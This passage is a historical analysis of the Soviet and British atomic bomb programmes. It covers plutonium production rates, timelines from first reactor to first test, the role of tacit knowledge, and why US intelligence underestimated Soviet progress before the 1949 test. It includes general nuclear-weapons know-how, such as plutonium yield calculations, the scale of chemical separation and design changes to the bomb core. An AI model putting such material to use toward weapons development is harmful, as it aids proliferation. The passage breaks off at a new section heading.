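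A reactor's power determines how fast it can make plutonium. Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of heat, so a reactor running at 100 megawatts, or 10⁸ joules a second, has about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ fissions a second, or 2.7 × 10²³ a day. In a graphite reactor that runs on natural uranium, roughly 0.85 atoms of uranium-238 turn into plutonium for every fission. That comes to 2.3 × 10²³ atoms of plutonium a day, or about 90 grams.

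The core of RDS-1 needed about 6 kilograms, so the reactor would have had to run for

6,000 g ÷ 90 g a day ≈ 67 days.

If reactor A had run steadily from 22 June 1948, its fuel would have contained enough plutonium for a bomb by 28 August. The test took place a year and a day later.

The table shows how long each step took, using dates from Shamberg and from Kovalchuk and colleagues. The last column compares those dates with the resolution of June 1946, in which the USSR Council of Ministers told Khariton to have a plutonium bomb ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948. The ministers did not set dates for the plutonium plants in that resolution, so the column shows when each step would have had to happen to meet the deadline, given how long the later steps actually took.

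| Step | Actual date | Days since previous step | Date needed to meet the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 starts | 25 December 1946 | | 28 April 1945 |
| Reactor A reaches full power | 22 June 1948 | 545 | 25 October 1946 |
| Plant B, for chemical separation, opens | 22 December 1948 | 183 | 26 April 1947 |
| First plutonium from plant B reaches plant V, for metal | 26 February 1949 | 66 | 1 July 1947 |
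| First plutonium metal | 14 April 1949 | 47 | 17 August 1947 |
| Core finished | Early August 1949 | About 110 | Early December 1947 |
| Test | 29 August 1949 | About 25 | 1 January 1948 |

The bomb was 20 months late, but the original date had never been realistic. To meet it at the project's actual pace, F-1 would have had to start before the war in Europe ended. The ministers had also ordered a uranium gun bomb for June 1948, but the project never produced it because the diffusion plant had even worse problems than the reactor.

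Four months of the delay after August 1948 came from the chemical plant, which was not yet open. Until it opened, even a perfect reactor would only have produced a stock of radioactive slugs that no one could use. Some waiting was unavoidable anyway, because fuel just out of a reactor is so radioactive that it has to cool for weeks or months before processing. Some of the future plutonium is also still neptunium, half of which decays into plutonium about every two and a half days.

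Plant B was late partly because the chemists had very little plutonium to practise on. In December 1947 they had only micrograms in solution, and they didn't finish developing the industrial process until the summer of 1948, after the reactor had started. The builders had begun the plant in December 1946, before they could know exactly what it would have to do.

Separating the plutonium was also a huge job. Plant B recovered only 100 grams from each tonne of uranium, so a 6-kilogram core required dissolving about 60 tonnes of highly radioactive metal. At the rates Shamberg gives, this took around 700 tonnes of nitric acid, 660 tonnes of sodium acetate solution and 120,000 tonnes of cooling water. Plant V then had to turn the product into pure metal. It made its first piece, weighing 8.7 grams, in April 1949 and took nearly four more months to finish the two halves of the core.

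It is less clear how much the reactor's breakdowns delayed the bomb. The stoppages of 1948 probably caused little delay, since plant B could not have used the fuel any sooner. The shutdown from January to March 1949 was more serious, because by then the plant was open and needed fuel. But fuel from 1948 must have supplied part of the first core, because the reactor, after restarting at the end of March, needed until about 7 June to make 6 kilograms of plutonium. That would have left only eight weeks for cooling, separation and metalworking. If the 1949 shutdown delayed the bomb, the delay was probably no longer than the shutdown itself, which lasted two or three months.

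### Which steps a stolen design could shorten

The United States took 957 days to get from starting its first reactor, in Chicago on 2 December 1942, to the Trinity test. The Soviet Union took 978 days to get from its first reactor, F-1, to its first bomb test, RDS-1. That was three weeks longer, even though the Soviets had a description of the finished bomb before they began.

The Soviets were faster in the first half, taking 545 days to get from F-1 to reactor A, while the Americans took 664 to get from the Chicago reactor to the first one at Hanford. Stolen and published information may well account for some of the gain. Kurchatov knew that a large graphite reactor would make plutonium and that the plutonium would work in a bomb, so he could plan the production reactor in parallel with F-1 and commit to a site and a designer long before F-1 worked. The Americans chose Hanford after their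 Chicago experiment had succeeded.

Once their production reactors were running, the Americans reached a test much faster. They took 293 days from the start of the first Hanford reactor to Trinity, while the Soviets took 433 days from the start of reactor A to their test. Part of the difference was capacity. Each Hanford reactor was designed for 250 megawatts, two and a half times the power of reactor A, and three were running by early 1945. The rest was mostly chemistry, metallurgy and repairs. A spy could report that slugs needed a tight aluminium skin, but the factory still had to learn to make tens of thousands of slugs that did not leak. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire mainly by doing the work and making mistakes.

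Plant B, the chemical plant, separated plutonium with a sodium acetate process developed by the Radium Institute in Leningrad, whereas the Americans had used bismuth phosphate. Intelligence may have helped the chemists understand the problem, but they had to show that their own process worked on their own fuel.

The spies saved the most time on the design of the bomb, but Khariton's team still had to wait for plutonium. By 1948 uranium ore was not delaying the test either. Mines in Eastern Europe delivered 447 tonnes of uranium that year, about three times what reactor A held. The plutonium plant was the last requirement to be met, and its completion date depended heavily on when Stalin gave the order.

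## Britain's bomb as a comparison: much of the knowledge, less of the effort

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, three years and a month after the Soviet Union, though it had looked much better placed in 1945. British physicists had been the first to show that a bomb was practicable, and some of them had helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, so Britain should have finished first if progress had depended mainly on knowledge. Britain also had a claim on the ore that the Combined Development Trust was buying. Of the three inputs, it mainly lacked the industrial plant.

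### The end of American help

Churchill and Roosevelt merged their countries' projects in August 1943. British teams then worked on gaseous diffusion in New York, electromagnetic separation at Berkeley, reactors in Montreal and the bomb itself at Los Alamos. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid motion, gave the Los Alamos physicists much of their practical understanding of implosion. William Penney, a mathematician, helped choose the target cities and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

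In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but the agreement did not bind Truman, and for years nobody could find the American copy. Someone had apparently filed it with a naval aide's papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, had to do with ships' guns. In April 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant.

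Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. It kept atomic secrets from every other country, including allies. British scientists still working in the United States could no longer see papers they had written a few days earlier. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, the spy in Canada, had helped harden opinion against sharing secrets while Congress was debating the bill. But Fuchs had given a Soviet courier a description of the bomb in June 1945, so the Soviet Union already had the design that the Act withheld from Britain.

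British ministers approved a production reactor in December 1945 without deciding to build a bomb. In October 1946 they were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant because of its cost when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late. He had just had a humiliating talk with his American counterpart, and he insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it". On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers agreed to make bombs. They put Penney in charge of the design but did not tell him until May.

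The written records had stayed at Los Alamos, so the British who had worked there put together a manual from memory. MacKenzie says in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that Fuchs was particularly useful, because he remembered a great deal and had also taken papers with him. The group could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the components. None of them, for example, could make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

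### Windscale

Britain chose plutonium because a reactor cost less than a separation plant that could supply as many bombs. This meant building the kind of plant its scientists knew least about. Much of their wartime experience was in separating uranium, and none of the British teams had worked at Hanford.

Britain's first small reactor started on 15 August 1947, and builders began work the next month on two production reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the plants, did not want to cool them with water as the Americans had. Water absorbs neutrons, so a sudden loss of it could speed up the chain reaction and melt the fuel, and few places in Britain were remote enough for that risk. He preferred helium, but most of it came from the United States, and the McMahon Act barred the Americans from supplying it for making weapons,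 so the engineers settled for air.

In 1948 Walter Zinn, an American reactor physicist, visited Britain under a limited agreement to share information. He gave the British crucial details about the Wigner effect, in which neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place and make graphite change shape. The designers had to alter the layout even though workers were already machining the graphite blocks.

Britain's first production reactor, at Windscale, started in October 1950, about 38 months after the country's first small reactor. The same step had taken the Soviet Union 18 months and the United States 22. Britain then took another 24 months to test a bomb, compared with 14 for the Soviet Union and 10 for the United States.

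Each Windscale reactor had a rated power of 180 megawatts, nearly twice that of reactor A in the Urals. One of them at full power could have made 6 kilograms of plutonium in a little over five weeks, by the same calculation as for reactor A. But errors in the design calculations kept the output lower than expected, and the separation plant did not receive its first radioactive fuel until 25 February 1952. The first piece of plutonium metal, cast on 31 March, was too impure for a bomb. Penney got his first shipment in June and needed a full core by 1 August. He met the deadline partly because improvements in the bomb let him use 15% less plutonium.

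### Penney's bomb

Like the Soviets, Penney's team set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but it made more changes. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish assembling it in flight. They then worried that it might go supercritical while the crew was assembling it, and in September 1950 Penney reluctantly changed the design of the core.

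In mid-1951 he changed it again, leaving a two-inch gap between the plutonium and the tamper, the heavy shell around it. The explosives could then get the tamper moving before it struck the plutonium, much as a hammer hits harder after a swing. This compressed the plutonium more but made the bomb less tolerant of an uneven implosion. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their molds, and the team never found a way to prevent this, so they filled the spaces with PVC adhesive tape. Firing trials in the summer of 1952 showed that the remaining flaws were small enough.

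The bomb went off aboard HMS *Plym*, a frigate anchored in the Monte Bello Islands off Western Australia. The design and the plutonium were ready within a few months of each other, so delivering the plutonium a year earlier would not by itself have brought the test forward by a year. Penney might have had a bomb ready sooner with the simpler American design, but he would have had no plutonium to put in it.

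### Money and priority

Britain spent £44 million building its nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953. That was between $120 million and $180 million, depending on whether one uses the exchange rate from after or before the pound's devaluation in 1949. The Manhattan Project had spent roughly $1.4 billion on facilities and equipment, at least eight times as much, in less than half the time.

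There is no similar figure for the Soviet Union, which hid its spending, but the two workforces can be roughly compared. By 1948 the Soviet project had roughly 120,000 miners, builders and other workers. At the start of 1952 the British program had just over 5,000 staff, with a little over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The British count leaves out industrial workers, so the true gap was smaller, though probably still very large.

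The British government also gave the bomb much less priority than its ministers' language implied. They had called the production reactor a matter of the highest urgency, but Penney had to compete for people with the guided-missile program. He first estimated that he needed 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500. When he asked for a separate site, the Royal Air Force refused to give up the airfield he was offered, so he had to take another. By contrast, Soviet ministers had given Khariton part of a nature reserve. The British project paid civil service salaries, so Hinton earned far less than his old employer, the chemical company ICI, had offered him.

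Britain was short of money. In early 1947 some of its factories closed for lack of coal, and it was living on American and Canadian loans. The Soviet Union had suffered much greater destruction, and many of its people were starving that winter, but it had more than three times Britain's population and a dictator who could take what the project needed from everyone else. British ministers had to weigh the bomb against houses and exports, and they had an ally with atomic bombs. Britain met its target of a test in 1952, three years after the Soviet test, which was 20 months behind its own deadline.

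By the end of 1946 Britain had received about 1,370 tonnes of uranium ore, several times what its first reactors needed, so a lack of uranium did not cause the British delay. Britain therefore shows fairly clearly how long it took to build the plant when a government had most of the other requirements but did not mobilize its economy for the task.

### From decision to test in five countries

The table gives the time from each country's firm political decision to its first test. It also gives a second reasonable starting date for each country, because governments rarely commit on a single day. The times are approximate where the sources give only a year.

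| Country | Decision used | First test | Years taken | Alternative start | Years taken from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942, Groves takes charge | July 1945 | 2.8 | 1939, Roosevelt backs early research | Nearly 6 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945, Special Committee | August 1949 | 4.0 | September 1942, order to resume research | 6.9 |
| Britain | January 1947, approval of a bomb | October 1952 | 5.7 | December 1945, approval of a reactor | 6.8 |
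| France | 1954, government commitment | February 1960 | 5 to 6 | 1955, weapons research centres | 4 to 5 |
| China | About 1955, start of program | October 1964 | About 9 | 1960, Soviet experts leave | About 4 |

The choice of start date matters most for China, where it more than halves the result. The Soviet Union refused to deliver the prototype bomb it had promised China, but it did supply a reactor, a cyclotron and design data for a uranium separation plant, and it trained thousands of engineers. Counting from 1960 therefore leaves out years of useful preparation.

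The comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union is more reliable. To have taken as long as Britain's project did after January 1947, the Soviet project would have to have begun in December 1943, but Kurchatov's laboratory had only about a hundred staff in 1944, which hardly counts as a national commitment. By the dates in the table, about 17 of the 37 months between the two countries' first tests came from Britain's later decision, and about 20 from its slower work afterwards. If Britain's project is dated instead from December 1945, when ministers approved the reactor, nearly all of the gap came from slower work.

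France and China started with more published information than the Soviets had in 1945, but neither built a bomb faster. This suggests that a lack of information was not what held them back, though other explanations are possible. France had strong political opposition to a bomb, and many French people thought only a superpower could build one until the British test persuaded them otherwise. China was very poor. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, gives a partial list of what a country needs, including chemists, computing power, money and institutions able to manage large construction projects. The five countries differed in nearly all of these, so their dates cannot show how many years each factor added or saved. The table also leaves out every country that tried and failed.

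### Whether a bomb can be copied from instructions

The British and Soviet teams both had a good description of the Nagasaki bomb but still had to repeat much of the work that had gone into it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute this to the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice. A later team can copy a drawing in minutes, but developing the skill again may be as hard as it was the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone stopped designing bombs for long enough, the skill would die out and a future government would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

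MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes Los Alamos itself. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb, but within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers told them that a new colleague took five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook on the subject and found that he couldn't. The interviewees had reasons to stress their own judgment, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. They had also mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave much less room for error than an early bomb does.

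Later programs had similar trouble. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb China had already tested, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion. One official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Chinese designers had earlier learned little from the Soviet weapons experts sent to help them, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but had not produced a bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. It had also lost a reactor to Israeli bombing in 1981.

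The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, however, which would be surprising if each team had lacked some essential skill. In the Nth Country Experiment, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates, but only on paper, and the hard part for Britain and the Soviet Union had been making the components.

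Nearly every national program had to produce its own fissile material while it designed the bomb, so it is hard to tell how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore is an exception, because it could draw on the American stock and had access to the records at Los Alamos. It opened in September 1952 and did not have a successful test until March 1955. Its first bomb, in 1953, was too weak to destroy the test tower. But the laboratory had deliberately tried new designs, including one that used a compound of uranium and hydrogen, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

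The argument describes the work of the Soviet project well. Khariton said his scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments despite the information from Fuchs. One practical reason, according to Gordin (quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues), was that even ordinary materials such as solder and washers were different in the Soviet Union, so Khariton's people had to measure how theirs behaved. When Khariton first asked for 70 staff, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing several times that number. In 1948 the project sent him an experienced mechanical engineer, General Nikolai Dukhov, to run the engineering. The argument explains less about the date of the Soviet test, because the designers did most of this work while waiting for plutonium.

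Britain is harder to reconcile with the argument. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union had none. Yet Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to copy the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that twenty people could have learned only part of what thousands were doing, and that other British organizations were slow to release skilled staff. They also count Britain's redesigns as evidence that copying is difficult. That is less convincing, because Penney knew what the American core looked like and changed the design to make the bomb safer in an aircraft and more efficient.

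Britain most needed skill in running production reactors and handling plutonium, which it could have learned at Hanford. If the United States had kept sharing what it knew, Hinton's engineers would probably have avoided some of their mistakes with the graphite, the reactor's output and the impure metal. Soviet engineers had even less help from people who had done the work before, but Stalin gave them enough labor and materials to make their mistakes early and fix them quickly.

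## Why American estimates were years out

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for one. The analysts had no agents inside the Soviet Union and had admitted from the start that they were partly guessing. But they had good evidence, from a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the Soviets were preparing to make uranium metal in large quantities. They explained this evidence away because it did not fit their estimates of Soviet ore.

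### Forecasts from 1944 to 1946

In September 1944, more than nine months before the Trinity test, Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, and his deputy, Conant, warned Stimson that the United States and Britain could not keep a monopoly indefinitely (Houghton 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). They thought complete secrecy would only lead the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret too. The table lists the main forecasts made over the next two years, taken from Houghton and from Gordin's essay *How Long Until Armageddon?*

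| Date | Forecaster | Years until a Soviet bomb | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | James Franck's committee of Chicago scientists | 3 to 4 | 1948–49 |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 | 1950–65 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | 6 | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
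| November 1945 | Irving Langmuir, chemist | 3 | 1948 |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 | 1947 |
| Early 1946 | Harrison Brown, chemist | 3 | 1949 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 | 1951 |

Among the lower forecasts, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected the Soviet bomb too late, Franck's committee and Brown were almost exactly right, and Langmuir expected it too soon. Gordin's claim that even the lower forecasts were too long is therefore only partly true.

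Most of the scientists who gave short forecasts had known Soviet physicists before the war and thought highly of them. They also believed that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret, which was that a bomb would work. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum warning the government not to use the American project as a guide to Soviet progress. They wrote that the United States had needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission, but that a country that knew a bomb would work could skip many of the experiments.

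Groves thought the hard part of building a bomb was industrial, and he asked industrialists whether the Soviets could manage it. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of Du Pont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow. Read recalled that the workers there had let machinery "pound itself to death", and he doubted that the Soviets would live long enough to build a plant like Hanford. On 1 June a government committee put the same question to executives from four of the project's contractors. Walter Carpenter, Du Pont's president, said that Hanford had taken 27 months and the help of at least 10,000 other companies. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years, even if they started with the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that they could make equipment precise enough for a uranium plant like his company's.

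Carpenter was too pessimistic, though not absurdly so. The Soviets had both a production reactor and a chemical separation plant three years and four months after Stalin's decree of August 1945.

Groves's forecasts varied with how hard he thought the Soviets would try. In September he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort. In October he said the time would depend on how "all-out" they went and how far they ignored security. His lowest figure, five years, was only about a year too long, but he moved away from it in November, when he assumed they would work in complete secrecy. Groves seems to have thought that a country could build a bomb quickly or secretly but not both. That was reasonable for a country that had to hire contractors, but Stalin could close off whole towns and send prisoners to build them.

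According to Gordin, people with more access to secret information tended to give longer forecasts. Groves and two of his senior scientists fit this pattern. Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was a bad guess. But Franck's committee and the 300 signatories at Los Alamos had also worked inside the project, and they gave shorter forecasts. A forecaster's idea of the hardest step probably mattered more than his clearance, and politics mattered too. Many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and a short monopoly was a good argument for it. Groves opposed it. Gordin sees similar interests in the armed forces, where the Air Force expected a Soviet bomb soon and the Navy expected it much later.

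### The official estimates

The first official estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, part of the small agency that became the CIA in 1947. It was one paragraph in a paper that covered all kinds of Soviet weapons and that the office described as "educated guesswork". Later estimates changed the dates very little, as the table shows. Most of the table's entries come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

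| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy water | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
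| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last two reports appeared five days before the test and three weeks after it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did somewhat better, forecasting in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951. Its date was also too late mainly because it thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent Truman the agency's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". It also said that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to extrapolate from what they knew.

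Gordin observes that people went on repeating "five years" as time passed, so the predicted date tended to get later. That describes public debate better than it does the CIA, which kept to mid-1953 from July 1948 onwards and so, by August 1949, was forecasting a bomb in just under four years.

### The American timetable

In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt explains how he and his colleagues made their estimates. An Army engineer led their unit, which had come from the Manhattan Project. Engineers plan a job by estimating the shortest time it could take and adding an allowance for delays. The analysts based the shortest time on the Manhattan Project, the only successful project they knew.

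In their estimate of 1 June 1947, American analysts believed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the first American one in Chicago, which had started 957 days before the Trinity test. Adding 957 days to 1 June 1947 gives 13 January 1950, and the analysts put the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb at January 1950.

Steury argues that the American project was a poor guide to Soviet timing because the Soviets had spies, published information, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. Yet the American timetable would have given almost the right date if the analysts had known that F-1, the Soviet experimental reactor, had started on 25 December 1946. Adding the 957 days that the Americans took from first reactor to first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The match is partly luck, because the Soviets were faster than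 the Americans in getting to a production reactor and slower afterwards. Still, the analysts' main mistake in calculating the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was to assume too late a date for the first reactor. Lowenhaupt says that they later put it in the middle or second half of 1947, which would account for their earliest date of mid-1950.

The most probable date included three more years for delays. Ore was one reason to expect delays, and export controls were another. Since April 1946, the controls had kept the Soviets from buying vacuum pumps and other equipment in the West. According to a March 1948 report, Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. Lowenhaupt later doubted that anyone could tell how much the controls had slowed the Soviets, and he thought the controls had pushed Soviet industry into making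 more of its own equipment.

According to the CIA's memo of July 1948, the analysts also had a report from inside the Soviet system that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This may well have been true, because the Soviet government had ordered that a plutonium bomb be ready by the beginning of 1948. The project could be far behind that deadline and still be years ahead of the American forecast.

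### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Berlin told the Americans that his former plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, had started producing 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He thought the calcium had something to do with slowing neutrons. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues recognized that it was for making uranium metal, because Auer had used calcium that way for the German project and Riehl was now working for the Soviets.

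By mid-January 1947 they had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to make it purer. No ordinary industry needed anything like that. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium, for removing traces of gas from radio tubes. American companies made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses.

The rest of the evidence was consistent with this. Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that calcium for reactor fuel had to be distilled to remove impurities such as boron. He later tested samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough. A source with access to the company's records produced documents showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, where the Americans already suspected Riehl's uranium plant was located. Riehl had sent his former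 secretary a letter with an Elektrostal postmark, and a German physicist who had gone there for a job interview described the work after returning. From mid-1947 a British agent at Bitterfeld supplied shipping figures box by box.

The amount of calcium set a limit on how much uranium the Soviets could make. Distillation would leave about 25 of the 30 tons. Since each ton of uranium metal takes at least 0.34 tons of calcium, 25 tons could yield at most

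25 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 74 tons of uranium.

A real plant uses more calcium than the reaction requires, so the analysts allowed for the excess and estimated 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate the Soviets could have made the fuel for reactor A, their first production reactor, in about three months.

This was an estimate of capacity. Actual production was much lower, at about 13 tonnes a month at Elektrostal in late 1946. The analysts were therefore right not to treat the calcium figures as a measure of output, but even 13 tonnes a month would fill a reactor the size of reactor A within a year.

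The report of 1 June 1947 instead concluded that the Soviet program was going badly and had probably made only enough metal for a very small reactor. It acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, the same as two of the American reactors at Hanford. But it estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which it considered too little for a project of that size.

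The ore figures do not justify that conclusion. The 514 tons of oxide contained roughly 400 tonnes of uranium, about twice the amount in F-1 and reactor A combined. In 1949 the analysts assumed that two reactors on the American scale would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that. On those figures, the supplies in the 1947 report would have lasted nearly five years. A shortage of ore might have limited how many bombs the Soviets could eventually build, but it did not make an early first bomb unlikely.

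The calcium and ore figures still did not match in mid-1949. The Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, but the estimated ore supply was enough for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts again relied on the ore figure, and their new estimate assumed that the Soviets would have either one large graphite reactor instead of two, or a heavy-water reactor.

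Meanwhile the Americans and British were confident enough about what the calcium was for that they planned to sabotage it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, suggested that his agent add boron to it. An American colleague remembered that the Manhattan Project had made boron that was nearly 90% boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, compared with 20% in natural boron. A tiny amount might therefore spoil the uranium without showing up in routine tests. The British had already received the boron when distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for a year. Undistilled calcium needed a larger dose, which the agent refused to add because he feared he would be caught. After the Soviet test, the boron went back into storage in the United States.

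### Heavy water or graphite

The July 1949 estimate introduced another mistake. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who dealt with atomic energy, wrote in his covering note that it was the first estimate in which reliable intelligence supported what had been "educated guesses". This intelligence included definite proof that the Soviets were preparing for large-scale production of heavy water. If they used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson did not rule out a graphite reactor, but he added that there were not even low-grade rumors of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for one.

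The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out that the CIA knew the Soviets could make heavy water but did not know they had chosen graphite for their production reactor.

Uranium for a graphite reactor has to be much purer than uranium for a heavy-water reactor, and the Bitterfeld papers showed that the Soviets had specified calcium pure enough to make it. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had drawn the obvious conclusion that the Soviets planned to use graphite. He thought the Americans had missed it because they used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor and assumed the Soviets would too.

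The analysts could also have inferred from the purity requirements when F-1 started. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits taken straight from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realized that they had started F-1 in between and learned from it what a reactor could tolerate. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the new limits came from experiments with a partial model of a reactor.

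Arneson's note also mentions that the Soviets had apparently completed a chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. The analysts considered this when they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date, but they thought they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had during the war. In fact, the Soviets had opened their plutonium separation plant in December 1948.

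### How the Americans detected the test

The Americans found out about the test through a program that did not depend on any forecast. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions. An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949 (Burr 2009). An explosion above ground throws up radioactive dust that can drift for thousands of miles, so weather planes carried paper filters downwind of the Soviet Union to catch it.

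On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a weather-reconnaissance version of the B-29 bomber, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. When it landed, technicians found radioactivity on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. More planes went up to collect samples. The British had no routine flight until 14 September, so they sent special flights to meet the radioactive cloud north of Scotland. The Navy found fission products in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. According to Foreign Policy (2019), radioactivity had not been so high since the American tests in the Pacific in 1948.

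The chemists then had to show that the dust came from a bomb and work out when it had gone off. Fission produces radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of about 13 days and strontium-89 has one of about 50 days, so the ratio of barium to strontium halves roughly every 17 days. Chemists can therefore calculate from the ratio how long ago the fission took place. If several pairs of isotopes give the same age, all the fission happened at once, as in an explosion. Material leaking from a reactor would contain fission products of many ages.

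Tracerlab, a private company working for the air force, did the first analysis, and Los Alamos checked it using a separate sample. The air force concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper between 27 and 30 August. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to 27 to 29 August. Researchers later found weak sound signals in the records of two listening stations, which helped them time the explosion to within about ten minutes.

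On 9 September, Hillenkoetter told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). The first cause he suggested was an atomic explosion in Asia. By 14 September, according to Houghton, 95% of the American experts examining the data were sure of it. On 20 September, Bush and other senior scientists told the air force that they agreed with its findings. The same day, the CIA issued its memorandum giving mid-1953 as the most probable date of a Soviet bomb.

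Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, partly so that the Soviets could not announce it first. He did not say when it had happened or how the Americans knew. The Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret and had not known that the United States could detect it. Their spies in the British embassy soon told them how it had done so. In public they suggested that they had possessed the bomb since 1947, when Molotov had declared that it was no longer a secret.

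### Hillenkoetter's defense

On 17 October Hillenkoetter appeared before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He said that his agency had erred by "a few months" and that he didn't think it had been taken by surprise. According to Burr's summary, the committee was unconvinced. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, read out the estimate that had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate" and saw no sign that the CIA would do better in future. Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

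The error was nearly four years, measured from the date Hillenkoetter had called most probable. He had instead measured it from mid-1950, ten months after the test. But his memo to Truman had called that date remotely possible, so he could hardly present it as his forecast.

Another senator, Edwin Johnson, asked whether the Soviets could have found the best method without help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Fuchs confessed a few months later, but Steury notes that in July 1950 the CIA still did not believe the Soviets had benefited from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

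### Explanations for the error

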